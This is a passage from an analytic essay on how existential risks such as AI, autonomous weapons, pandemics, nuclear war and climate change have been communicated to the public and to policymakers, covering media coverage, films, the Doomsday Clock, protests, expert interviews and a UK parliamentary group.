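Other writers worked from the BBC's version, much as they later did with the car-crash comparison. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) cited the BBC and added the phrase "Terminator style". In *Robot uprising to be studied*, a column in a local Canadian newspaper, Hill found three of the dangers on the BBC's list "perfectly reasonable" and ridiculed the fourth. The *Independent* illustrated Legge's *Will machines kill mankind?* (2012) with a photograph of a robot playing the violin.

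The emphasis on AI in the news coverage was already present in the university's announcement, which began with a 1965 prediction of an "ultra-intelligent machine" and gave AI far more space than any other danger. It also quoted Jaan Tallinn's remark that, when he felt pessimistic, he thought an accident with AI was a likelier cause of his death than cancer or heart disease. Price had warned of a "Pandora's box" moment. One headline combined Tallinn's and Price's remarks with "RISE of the MACHINES". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, Martin Rees's influence led the centre to take on subjects such as synthetic biology and runaway climate change.

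Even so, a reporter could write a broader story from the same news. *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012) listed escaped robots alongside nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change.

A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, blamed the ridicule on a "silliness heuristic", by which people decide at a glance whether a message deserves any thought. An old university investigating a wild threat makes an entertaining contrast, and editors illustrate the story with a familiar image of dangerous machines. Other outlets copy the story, and journalists form their own impression of the subject from these pictures. Researchers could avoid this by using very dull language, such as "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but then the public and funders would probably ignore them.

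The coverage made the centre better known. Somebody had announced it on the forum LessWrong in April 2012, but *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012) was posted there in November by a user who had first heard of the centre within the previous hour. The reactions of one forum user and one scornful columnist can't show what most readers concluded. The centre survived the ridicule and later attracted grants and staff, but there is no way to tell whether the headlines helped or hurt it.

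### Hawking, Musk and the open letters of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers signed it. The letter mentioned ending disease and poverty and avoiding "potential pitfalls", but not extinction. But Hawking had told the BBC a month earlier that AI could end the human race, and Musk had compared developing it to summoning a demon. Reporters covering the letter could therefore quote much more alarming statements from its two most famous signatories.

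A second letter, presented that July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* described the signatories as "a couple thousand or so" people "led by" Hawking and Musk, whom it called a "noted AI doomsayer". Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* reported nearly 14,000 signatures in the same week. Vice may have used an earlier count or included only the experts.

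Specialists debated whether autonomous weapons should be banned. Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, argued that a ban wouldn't work and that armed robots might cause fewer casualties than armed people. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons* that cheap "micro-robots" could let someone kill thousands of people anonymously.

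Hawking feared that machines might replace humanity, whereas Russell and his co-authors feared that people would use machines for mass murder. Because Hawking and Musk had signed both letters, a casual reader could easily have confused the two warnings.

Famous names brought attention, but there is little evidence that they changed opinions. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, an article quoting Hawking had no detectable effect on what Americans wanted their government to do about military AI. Musk announced his gift to the Future of Life Institute in the same month as the first letter, but he was already worried about AI, so the gift doesn't show that the letter persuaded him.

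### Slaughterbots

Stuart Russell thought the campaign against autonomous weapons was failing because officials didn't understand it. In an interview with Crowder (2017), he recalled a senior US defence official who told him "with a straight face" that there was no risk of such weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer in the *Terminator* films. Russell had been trying to explain a different danger, that one person can control only a few drones by hand but can launch as many as they can buy if the drones choose their own targets.

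Stuart Russell wrote a one-page outline for the short film *Slaughterbots* and found a production company, which changed most of the outline. The Future of Life Institute paid for the film, which lasts just under eight minutes. In it, the head of an invented company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. Fictional news reports then show swarms of the drones killing US senators and student protesters. Everything that flies in the film is computer-generated.

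The institute released it in November 2017 to coincide with a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. By 22 December more than 2 million people had viewed it and it had led to dozens of news stories, according to CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), in which the defence analyst Paul Scharre called it great propaganda and a miserable failure as an argument. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he objected to. The film's makers had answers to most of them, some from Russell's earlier interview and some from a reply to Scharre, which the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes:

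| What Scharre said the film assumed | The makers' position |
|---|---|
| Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction | Factories already mass-produce the Switchblade, a small drone designed to kill people |
| No effective defence exists | Russell knew of none that would stop a large swarm |
| Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists | A treaty could keep large quantities off the market, as the one on chemical weapons has |
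| Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks | A few people could launch almost any number of autonomous drones |

The Switchblade shows that governments buy small lethal drones, but its wingspan is 0.6 metres and a soldier guides it to the target. It doesn't show that any government would build millions of palm-sized drones for massacres. Russell and Scharre disagreed less about terrorists than they seemed to. Russell agreed that small groups would be able to make a few such weapons, and wanted a treaty mainly to prevent mass production.

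Other commentators were just as divided. Callender (2017) objected in *Why the Effort to Ban 'Killer Robots' in Warfare Is Misguided* to a "shock campaign" that included a website for the fake company. A writer for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, tried a rough design and concluded that the drones would not be difficult to mass-produce. He estimated that a drone's computer, with two phone cameras, would be about the size of a sugar cube.

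When the institute released a sequel in December 2021, Jones (2021) answered the old criticism in *Special Newsletter* by saying that armies had since used slaughterbots in battle, but he gave no example. Earlier that year, a UN panel had reported that a drone capable of attacking by itself may have pursued fighters in Libya, but it didn't establish that the drone had chosen its own targets or killed anyone.

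The film succeeded as publicity. Its title became a common name for these weapons, and Andrew Yang used it when he called for a global ban during his US presidential campaign (Slashdot, *Andrew Yang Warns Against 'Slaughterbots' and Urges Global Ban on Autonomous Weaponry*). The diplomatic results were much smaller. Governments at the 2017 meeting agreed to keep talking. Russell considered this satisfactory but thought a ban within a decade was less likely than not. The talks worked by consensus, so a single country could block an agreement. Jones wrote in 2021 that there were still no legal restrictions on the weapons.

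### Villains in disaster films

The company head in *Slaughterbots* is an effective villain, but he was the production company's idea and had little to do with Russell's point about numbers. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza saw a similar problem in disaster films. They complained, in a passage that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quote, that films about environmental catastrophe "constantly ascribe disasters to corporate greed and a flawed society". They wrote that no major Hollywood film had blamed such a disaster on ignorance of how ecosystems work.

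Kareiva and Carranza considered ignorance of how stresses interact the greatest environmental source of existential risk. Several stresses may reinforce one another in ways that nobody predicted, even if every company obeys the law. A public that has learned to look for villains might demand prosecutions and see no reason to pay for ecological research.

That is plausible, but the quoted passage contains no evidence that films have changed what people want governments to do. Real companies also sometimes hide the damage they cause, so a viewer who looks for greed behind an oil spill may be right.

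### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used the same image since 1947, when the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the atomic bomb, drew a clock for its cover. Midnight stands for catastrophe. These are some of its settings:

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | first appearance |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | the first Soviet nuclear test |
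| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | the end of the Cold War |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | North Korea's weapons tests, tension between nuclear powers, slow action on climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | the collapse of arms-control agreements, climate change, disinformation |

In the early years of the Doomsday Clock, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the hands. By 2018, a board of scientists and security experts moved them after discussing the year's events. The board members asked whether humanity was safer or in greater danger compared with the year before and with the whole period since 1947. They had no formula for converting the answers into minutes to midnight.

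The Clock's settings therefore can't be read as measurements. The time left in 2020 was about a tenth of the time left in 1991, but the board did not claim that the danger had grown tenfold. Steven Pinker called the Clock a propaganda stunt in *Enlightenment Now* because it doesn't follow any objective indicator. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, it stood at seven minutes to midnight, further away than in 2018. The crisis lasted less than two weeks, too short for the *Bulletin* to react. As Beard and Bronson point out, the story of Vasili Arkhipov and the Soviet submarine remained largely unknown until 2002, so the board could not have taken it into account at the time.

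Kennette Benedict, a former director of the *Bulletin*, described the Clock as a metaphor and a reminder. That is a reasonable defence, but if the Clock is a metaphor, a change of 20 seconds should not matter much. The scale also creates a problem for the board, because a warning is more newsworthy if the hands move, but there is less and less room before midnight. The board moved the hands by ten seconds in 2023 and by one second in 2025.

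Beard and Bronson call the Clock perhaps the most widely recognised symbol of existential danger. Bronson ran the *Bulletin* when she wrote this, but few other candidates come to mind. Journalists can report each new setting in a short article, with a number and a comparison with earlier years. No one knows whether the 2018 and 2020 settings changed anyone's opinion or any government's policy. An effect on policy would be hard to identify because governments have many other reasons for signing or leaving arms treaties, and the board moves the hands in response to those same decisions.

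### Extinction Rebellion and the school strikes

Climate protesters brought the word "extinction" into daily news without relying on research centres or celebrity scientists. Extinction Rebellion launched in London on 31 October 2018 and blocked five bridges over the Thames a few weeks later. In April 2019 its members occupied several sites in central London for more than a week, and police arrested over a thousand people.

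The Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg started her school strike in August 2018, and by March 2019 students around the world were joining. She told a UN summit that September that "we are in the beginning of a mass extinction".

Bertrand Russell had explained the tactic almost sixty years earlier. Beard and Bronson quote his reasons for adding civil disobedience to the ordinary campaign against nuclear weapons. He said the press was getting used to the campaign and beginning to doubt its news value, so he wanted "such actions as the press is sure to report". Reporters will cover a blocked bridge whether or not they find the protesters' argument convincing.

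The protesters used "extinction" in more than one sense. Often they meant the loss of other species, which would be an existential catastrophe only if it also destroyed humanity or its prospects. At other times they meant the deaths of billions of people. In October 2019 the BBC interviewer Andrew Neil asked a spokeswoman for the scientific basis of the claim that billions would die, and she conceded that some scientists disputed it. Existential-risk researchers usually gave much lower odds. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change within a century at about 1 in 1,000. Some of these researchers used the word for an unlikely worst case rather than the disaster already under way that protesters were describing, so the two groups seemed to agree more than they did.

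On 1 May 2019, soon after the London occupation ended, the House of Commons approved a motion declaring a climate emergency. In June the government made net-zero emissions by 2050 a legal target. The protests may have made both steps easier, but ministers had asked their advisers to examine such a target two weeks before Extinction Rebellion launched.

### Warnings from inside the AI companies

In 2012 and 2015 most of the people who publicly warned about AI were academics and wealthy outsiders. By 2023 some of the people building the most advanced systems were also warning about it. In May of that year the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A month later, *TIME* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, with the letters A and I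 highlighted. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection if they spoke publicly about the risks. Company leaders and former staff were still issuing warnings in 2026.

Claims about the likelihood of disaster had changed too. Price said in 2012 that nobody knew how serious the danger was, and the letter of January 2015 included no probability. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. This is one person's judgement, and "really badly" is vaguer than "extinction", but the public could no longer assume that everyone who worried about AI thought disaster unlikely.

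An executive's warning about a product is hard to interpret. It could frighten customers or invite regulation, which makes it more credible than praise. It could also serve as advertising, because saying that a machine could end civilisation implies that it is powerful. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complained instead that reporters ignored how much effective altruists and the related rationalist community had shaped the debate.

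Counts of later coverage show that its tone changed but extinction did not come to dominate it. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found much more language of warning and danger after the chatbot's release in November 2022, and more references to unspecified "AI risks".

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an AI model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles. Existential risks came fifth out of six categories, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. Paywalls and missing pages kept them from retrieving about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, so the exact order may be unreliable. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found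 that risk priorities also differed between countries, and between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the United States.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading American newspapers were generally cautious and wrote more about current uses of AI than about speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only the people who made or sold an AI tool discussed it. AI companies could therefore be a source of both frightening predictions and favourable product stories.

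The best evidence about persuasion in this period comes from Hoes and Gilardi's 2024 experiments, in which headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The experiments compared kinds of news about AI, but did not test whether the same warning is more convincing from an executive than from a philosopher.

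## Interviews with practitioners and the advice they gave

People who have tried to get a minister to listen to a scientist know more about how to do it than experiments on reactions to headlines can show. In 2017 and 2018, a team at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore conducted 64 interviews to collect such experience. *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado et al., 2019) reports the results and gives advice based on them.

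The interviews were about global catastrophic biological risks, a term the Center for Health Security used for biological threats that could cause a sudden, worldwide disaster too large for governments, international bodies and companies to control together. The Open Philanthropy Project paid for the study, according to the press release *Center for Health Security makes recommendations for heightening awareness and motivating action* (2019).

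### The Johns Hopkins study

In 2017 the team held 44 telephone interviews with experts from 11 countries. The interviews usually lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The experts included life scientists, historians of plagues, doctors, security specialists and researchers on existential risk. The team asked them what counts as a global catastrophic biological risk, how to prevent or contain one, and how to speak about it persuasively.

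In April and May 2018 the team interviewed people who had helped bring earlier dangers to public attention: seven on nuclear winter, seven on bioterrorism and six on climate change. The researchers looked for common themes in both sets of interviews and wrote a dozen recommendations.

One obstacle was that the experts disagreed about what the danger was. Most thought first of natural pandemics such as the Black Death or the 1918 influenza. Those who followed biotechnology worried more about engineered pathogens, because humanity had recovered from every natural pandemic so far. Some included malaria and HIV, which kill millions over many years, while one expert would not call anything below 5 billion deaths existential.

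Many interviewees also disliked the term "global catastrophic biological risk". They found it clumsy, alarmist and hard to translate, and some thought it would sound like a "boutique interest of the developed world". One said that people in poorer countries would answer that their children were already dying of malaria and tuberculosis.

Politicians were hard to interest in something that had not happened. One interviewee had struggled to get appointments with senior congressional staff to discuss bioterrorism. Members of Congress began contacting him the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another interviewee thought the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn had done more to raise awareness than his own efforts.

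Scientists who spoke out also risked their careers. The night before a conference in 1982, a NASA administrator called a contractor and told him not to present his findings on nuclear winter. Another interviewee said a scientist who campaigned on nuclear policy would face ridicule and lose professional standing.

The main recommendations concerned the audience, the messenger and the call to action:

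| | Advice | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Say "pandemic", and relate it to what each audience cares about, such as jobs, security or everyday disease | The word makes most people think of influenza, not engineered pathogens |
| Messenger | Train scientists to speak to the public, and have them disclose their values and conflicts of interest | A well-known scientist's politics can make people distrust the science |
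| Call to action | Offer practical steps, avoid extreme scenarios and point out benefits in ordinary years | A moderate scenario may justify only moderate preparations |

The best framing seemed to depend on the audience. One interviewee remembered a "chill effect" among delegates at the United Nations in 1989 when they learned that a nuclear war between the superpowers could harm their own countries too. But an interviewee from the medical and humanitarian community thought the public reacted more strongly to the destruction of cities than to a famine afterwards.

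The advice interviewees agreed on most was to offer a solution. One bioterrorism expert called this "hurt 'em and heal 'em", meaning that the speaker describes the danger and then says what to do about it. Experiments on frightening messages support this advice, but not some interviewees' further claim that fear alone drives people away. The advice has a weakness when the available action has little effect. Schoch-Spana and colleagues cited recycling as a step that made climate change seem more manageable, but recycling does little to reduce most households' greenhouse gas emissions.

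The interviewees disagreed about whether to argue for preparedness by citing its benefits in ordinary years. Many said that better disease surveillance and stronger hospitals would help with today's outbreaks as well as a catastrophe, which makes it easier to persuade a government to support them. One objected that preparing for a "rainy day in Florida" is different from preparing for a major hurricane. If officials treat the worst case as a larger version of a familiar problem, they may never fund what only the worst case requires. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different measures. Surveillance is useful every year, while a large stockpile of protective equipment for an unusually deadly pathogen might never be needed. A campaigner who mentions only everyday benefits will find it hard to argue for the stockpile.

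#### What the interviews can support

The interviewees had seen things that the team could not have learned from a survey, such as how an agency puts pressure on a scientist. They are less reliable on what persuades an audience, because advocates remember which talks went well but seldom know what the audience would have done without them. One interviewee called it "transformative" when the US defense secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could threaten a city, but nobody seems to have measured whether the demonstration changed anyone's mind.

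The choice of cases is a larger problem. Nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change all became famous, and the team interviewed people who had helped make them famous. If scientists whose warnings failed also used vivid props and offered solutions, those methods can't explain why other warnings succeeded. The centre was also partly studying its own past, because D. A. Henderson, a leading campaigner on bioterrorism, had founded it in 1998.

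Carl Sagan's nuclear winter campaign also broke some of the rules that the team drew from it. His group based its main case on a very large war of 5,000 megatons, and he went to the public before the scientific paper appeared. Other scientists criticised him for both. But the warning reached Gorbachev, who later cited it, so it is unclear from the interviews whether Sagan succeeded despite these choices or partly because of them.

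### Informing or persuading

The Johns Hopkins team wrote for people who had already decided that others should act. Alexandra Freeman, who directed a centre for risk communication at Cambridge, instead asked at the 2018 conference there whether anyone can describe a risk without bias, with the sole aim of giving people a realistic view. In *Communicating (Existential) Risks Responsibly (CCCR2018)*, Freeman (2019) argued that context, wording and pictures can make the same number look large or small, so a communicator can make an audience care about a risk or ignore it.

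The forecasting tournament of 2022 provides figures for an example. A message meant to inform might read:

Among specialists, the median estimate of the chance that a catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 20%. Among forecasters with good track records it was 9%, and nobody knows which group is closer to the truth.

A message meant to persuade might use the same study:

> Experts believe there is a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people, perhaps within your children's lifetimes. An early-warning system for disease could help stop one. You can ask your MP to support it.

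Each sentence in the second message is defensible, but the message leaves out the lower estimate and the doubt. It also uses a figure for all kinds of catastrophe to support a measure against only one kind. It does give readers something to do, though. A minister who wanted to calm people could cite the same study to say that the best forecasters think there is a 91% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe.

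Even the first message isn't neutral. Its writer chose to mention the 20% before the 9%, and to give the risk up to 2100 instead of the risk for a single year, which would be about 1 in 350 by the specialists' estimate. A writer can reduce the bias by giving both estimates, the period and the chance that nothing happens, but still has to put something first.

Freeman suggested that a "risk ladder" might help. It lists dangers in order of probability, so that people can compare an unfamiliar one with others they know. Her centre was only beginning to study such ladders. They need the same care as the earlier comparison with car crashes, because a catastrophe can happen without killing a given person. By the specialists' figure, a catastrophe in any one year is about 27 times as likely as a given American's death in a crash. But if it killed a tenth of humanity, that American would be less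 than three times as likely to die in it as in a crash.

Scientists and politicians may also have different concerns about the same number. In a 2018 paper on how the British government handles extreme risks, which Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quote, Claire Craig suggested that politicians worry about failing to act when they should, while scientists may worry more about reporting a finding that isn't robust.

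Suppose a new virus has a 10% chance of spreading widely and costing a country £50 billion, and the government could prevent this by spending £1 billion now. The expected loss is £5 billion, so the spending is worthwhile. But no scientist would publish a claim that had only a 10% chance of being true. If a minister asks whether scientists have shown that the virus will spread, the answer is no, and the minister may take that as advice to do nothing. An adviser can avoid this by giving the probability and letting the minister weigh it against the cost.

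Craig's description fits a danger better when it is already in the news. One Johns Hopkins interviewee expected policymakers to put unlikely catastrophes in the "way-too-hard category" and work on something else. Politicians may fear blame for inaction only when they think voters will notice.

### Whether to seek a mass audience

Many effective altruists were wary of the mass media. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, published by the Centre for Effective Altruism, Vaughan (2017) compared ways of spreading a message by how much of it survives. In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a sentence from one to the next and little of it survives, whereas a forwarded email arrives as an exact copy. Effective altruism consists of many connected, nuanced ideas, and Vaughan argued that some ways of spreading them lose the nuance.

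The idea became influential inside the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* listed it as one of the organisation's working models. Another model on the list recommended making people more sympathetic to the movement's ideas as well as more aware of them. In *Harvard EA's 2018–19 Vision*, a student organiser worried that even introductory talks might distort those ideas and damage the group's reputation.

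The car-crash story of 2016 is a good example of what they feared, because within days a modelling assumption was being treated as an estimate. But the number of people reached also matters. Suppose an article reaches 100,000 people and 10% understand it properly, while a series of long conversations reaches 100 people and 90% understand. The article produces 10,000 people who understand and 90,000 who don't, compared with 90 and 10 for the conversations. Which is better depends on how much harm a misunderstanding does. A reader who wrongly thinks that Stern measured the risk of extinction probably does little harm, but a government that misunderstands a warning about a new weapon might start to build one.

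Kaj_Sotala (2017), in *An argument for broad and inclusive "mindset-focused EA"*, argued for reaching a wide audience two months after Vaughan's post. He thought a region's general culture matters more than any particular group within it, and that effective altruists should therefore teach simple versions of their ideas to people who already support other causes, even ones the movement considers ineffective. They should keep the more demanding version, in his view, for those who want it. Later, a campaigner who had trained more than 500 activists wrote *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, a response to how people in the movement used the model.

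There are other reasons to doubt that avoiding publicity is safer. Journalists will write about the subject anyway, and may do it worse without help from researchers. A movement that grows mainly through long conversations is likely to recruit people who resemble its members, and critics already complained that the field was too narrow. Caution makes more sense for a group that needs a few skilled recruits than for one that wants a law, because legislators respond to voters.

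#### Information hazards

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. For example, a correct account of how to cause harm is more dangerous than a garbled one. The problem is most serious for biological threats, and the Johns Hopkins team advised communicators to use concrete scenarios when discussing them.

A scenario can be concrete about the consequences without describing the cause. One of the Johns Hopkins interviewees imagined empty supermarket shelves and people afraid to shake hands or go to work. Such details help the public picture a pandemic and are useless to anyone planning an attack.

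Deciding whether to publish at all is harder. Suppose ten people independently discover something dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to release. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Each therefore has a reason to consult others first and to give weight to their objections.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check a claim about a danger if the evidence is private, and they may suspect exaggeration. Defenders may need the same information as attackers. Jo Husbands, another contributor to the 2018 special issue that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduced, wrote about "dual-use" research, meaning beneficial research that someone could misuse. She wanted scientists to treat the possibility of misuse as part of their general responsibility to society, much as they already treat other ethical questions. She said this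 would make them "part of the solution". Her approach relies on researchers noticing dangers in work they want to continue.

### The parliamentary group

Some researchers tried to reach legislators directly. In *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (2018), Jones, O'Brien and Ryan recommended an all-party parliamentary group, where members of both Houses of Parliament meet to discuss a subject. These groups have no formal powers or public funding. The three also recommended attaching a note on long-term risks to every government bill and, eventually, creating a select committee on future generations.

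Cambridge students created the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017 and launched it in Parliament on 22 January 2018. CSER (2018) listed the MP Daniel Zeichner as chair and 17 other MPs and peers, including Martin Rees, as members. At the launch, the philosopher Onora O'Neill urged people to act on their duties to future generations, according to the Intergenerational Foundation's *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* (2018).

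The name was a framing choice. When CSER explained its support, it said it hoped for better discussions about "future generations, and hence existential risk". Politicians of any party can care about their grandchildren's future without accepting an argument about trillions of possible people. The subject of future generations also includes pensions, poverty and the climate, so members could join without being interested in extinction.

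Students and volunteers ran the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations until March 2019, when paid staff took over. *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) described its work from June 2020 to June 2021. In those 13 months the group spent about £63,500, employed the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff and held 13 events. Membership had grown from 23 in March 2019 to 108, or 7.5% of all MPs and peers, short of its 10% target. The group met 59% of its targets, against a goal of 80%, and had not finished its inquiry into long-term thinking.

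The staff claimed three policy successes:

- In 2020 the House of Lords set up a select committee on risk assessment and risk management. Hilton (2021), in *A little bit of funding goes a long way*, wrote that the group had pushed for it.
- The Scottish National Party promised a law requiring public bodies to consider the long-term consequences of their decisions. One of the group's vice-chairs, Philippa Whitford, had proposed a similar resolution at the party's conference in November 2020, which staff had helped to draft.
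- In March 2021 the British government promised to review how it assesses risks. Hilton had helped to write a paper on this, and the deputy national security adviser thanked him for contributing to the government's review of security and foreign policy.

Brian and Hilton estimated a 95% chance that the Scottish promise would not have happened without the group, and a 67% chance for the British one. Few campaigners publish such estimates. They admitted that their easy success might mean officials had already planned the review. The Lords committee won approval in April 2020, a few weeks into the pandemic, when Parliament had its own reason to examine the country's disaster planning.

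The group's claim of one major success for every £35,000 or so is harder to accept. Weighting the two successes by the group's own probabilities, 95% and 67%, changes the result little, giving 1.62 successes at about £39,000 each. The result depends much more on what counts as a success. Both of that year's successes were promises, and a government can review its methods without improving them. The cost also leaves out other people's work, such as the campaign by the magazine *The Big Issue* for a Future Generations Bill.

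The bill attracted interest from MPs but was still far from becoming law. In one week of January 2021, 66 MPs from eight parties met young supporters of the bill or took part in related sessions. But the government had already refused to support an earlier version, and Brian and Hilton noted that bills of this kind rarely become law. They advised other campaigners to push on doors "that will open if pushed". This is sensible advice for campaigners with small budgets, but it makes their influence harder to measure, because changes that meet little resistance might have happened anyway.

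Nearly everyone who assessed the group was close to it. Effective altruists provided much of its money, and *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, an entry on their forum, puts the total by June 2022 at more than $310,000. Giving What We Can's *APPG Future Generations*, a listing for donors, credits the group with helping to establish a similar one in Ukraine's parliament. When the staff surveyed contacts outside Parliament, all the respondents said the group had influenced their work for the better, but only 64% said it had made them more aware of catastrophic risks. The percentages Brian and Hilton report from this survey are all consistent with there being only 11 respondents.
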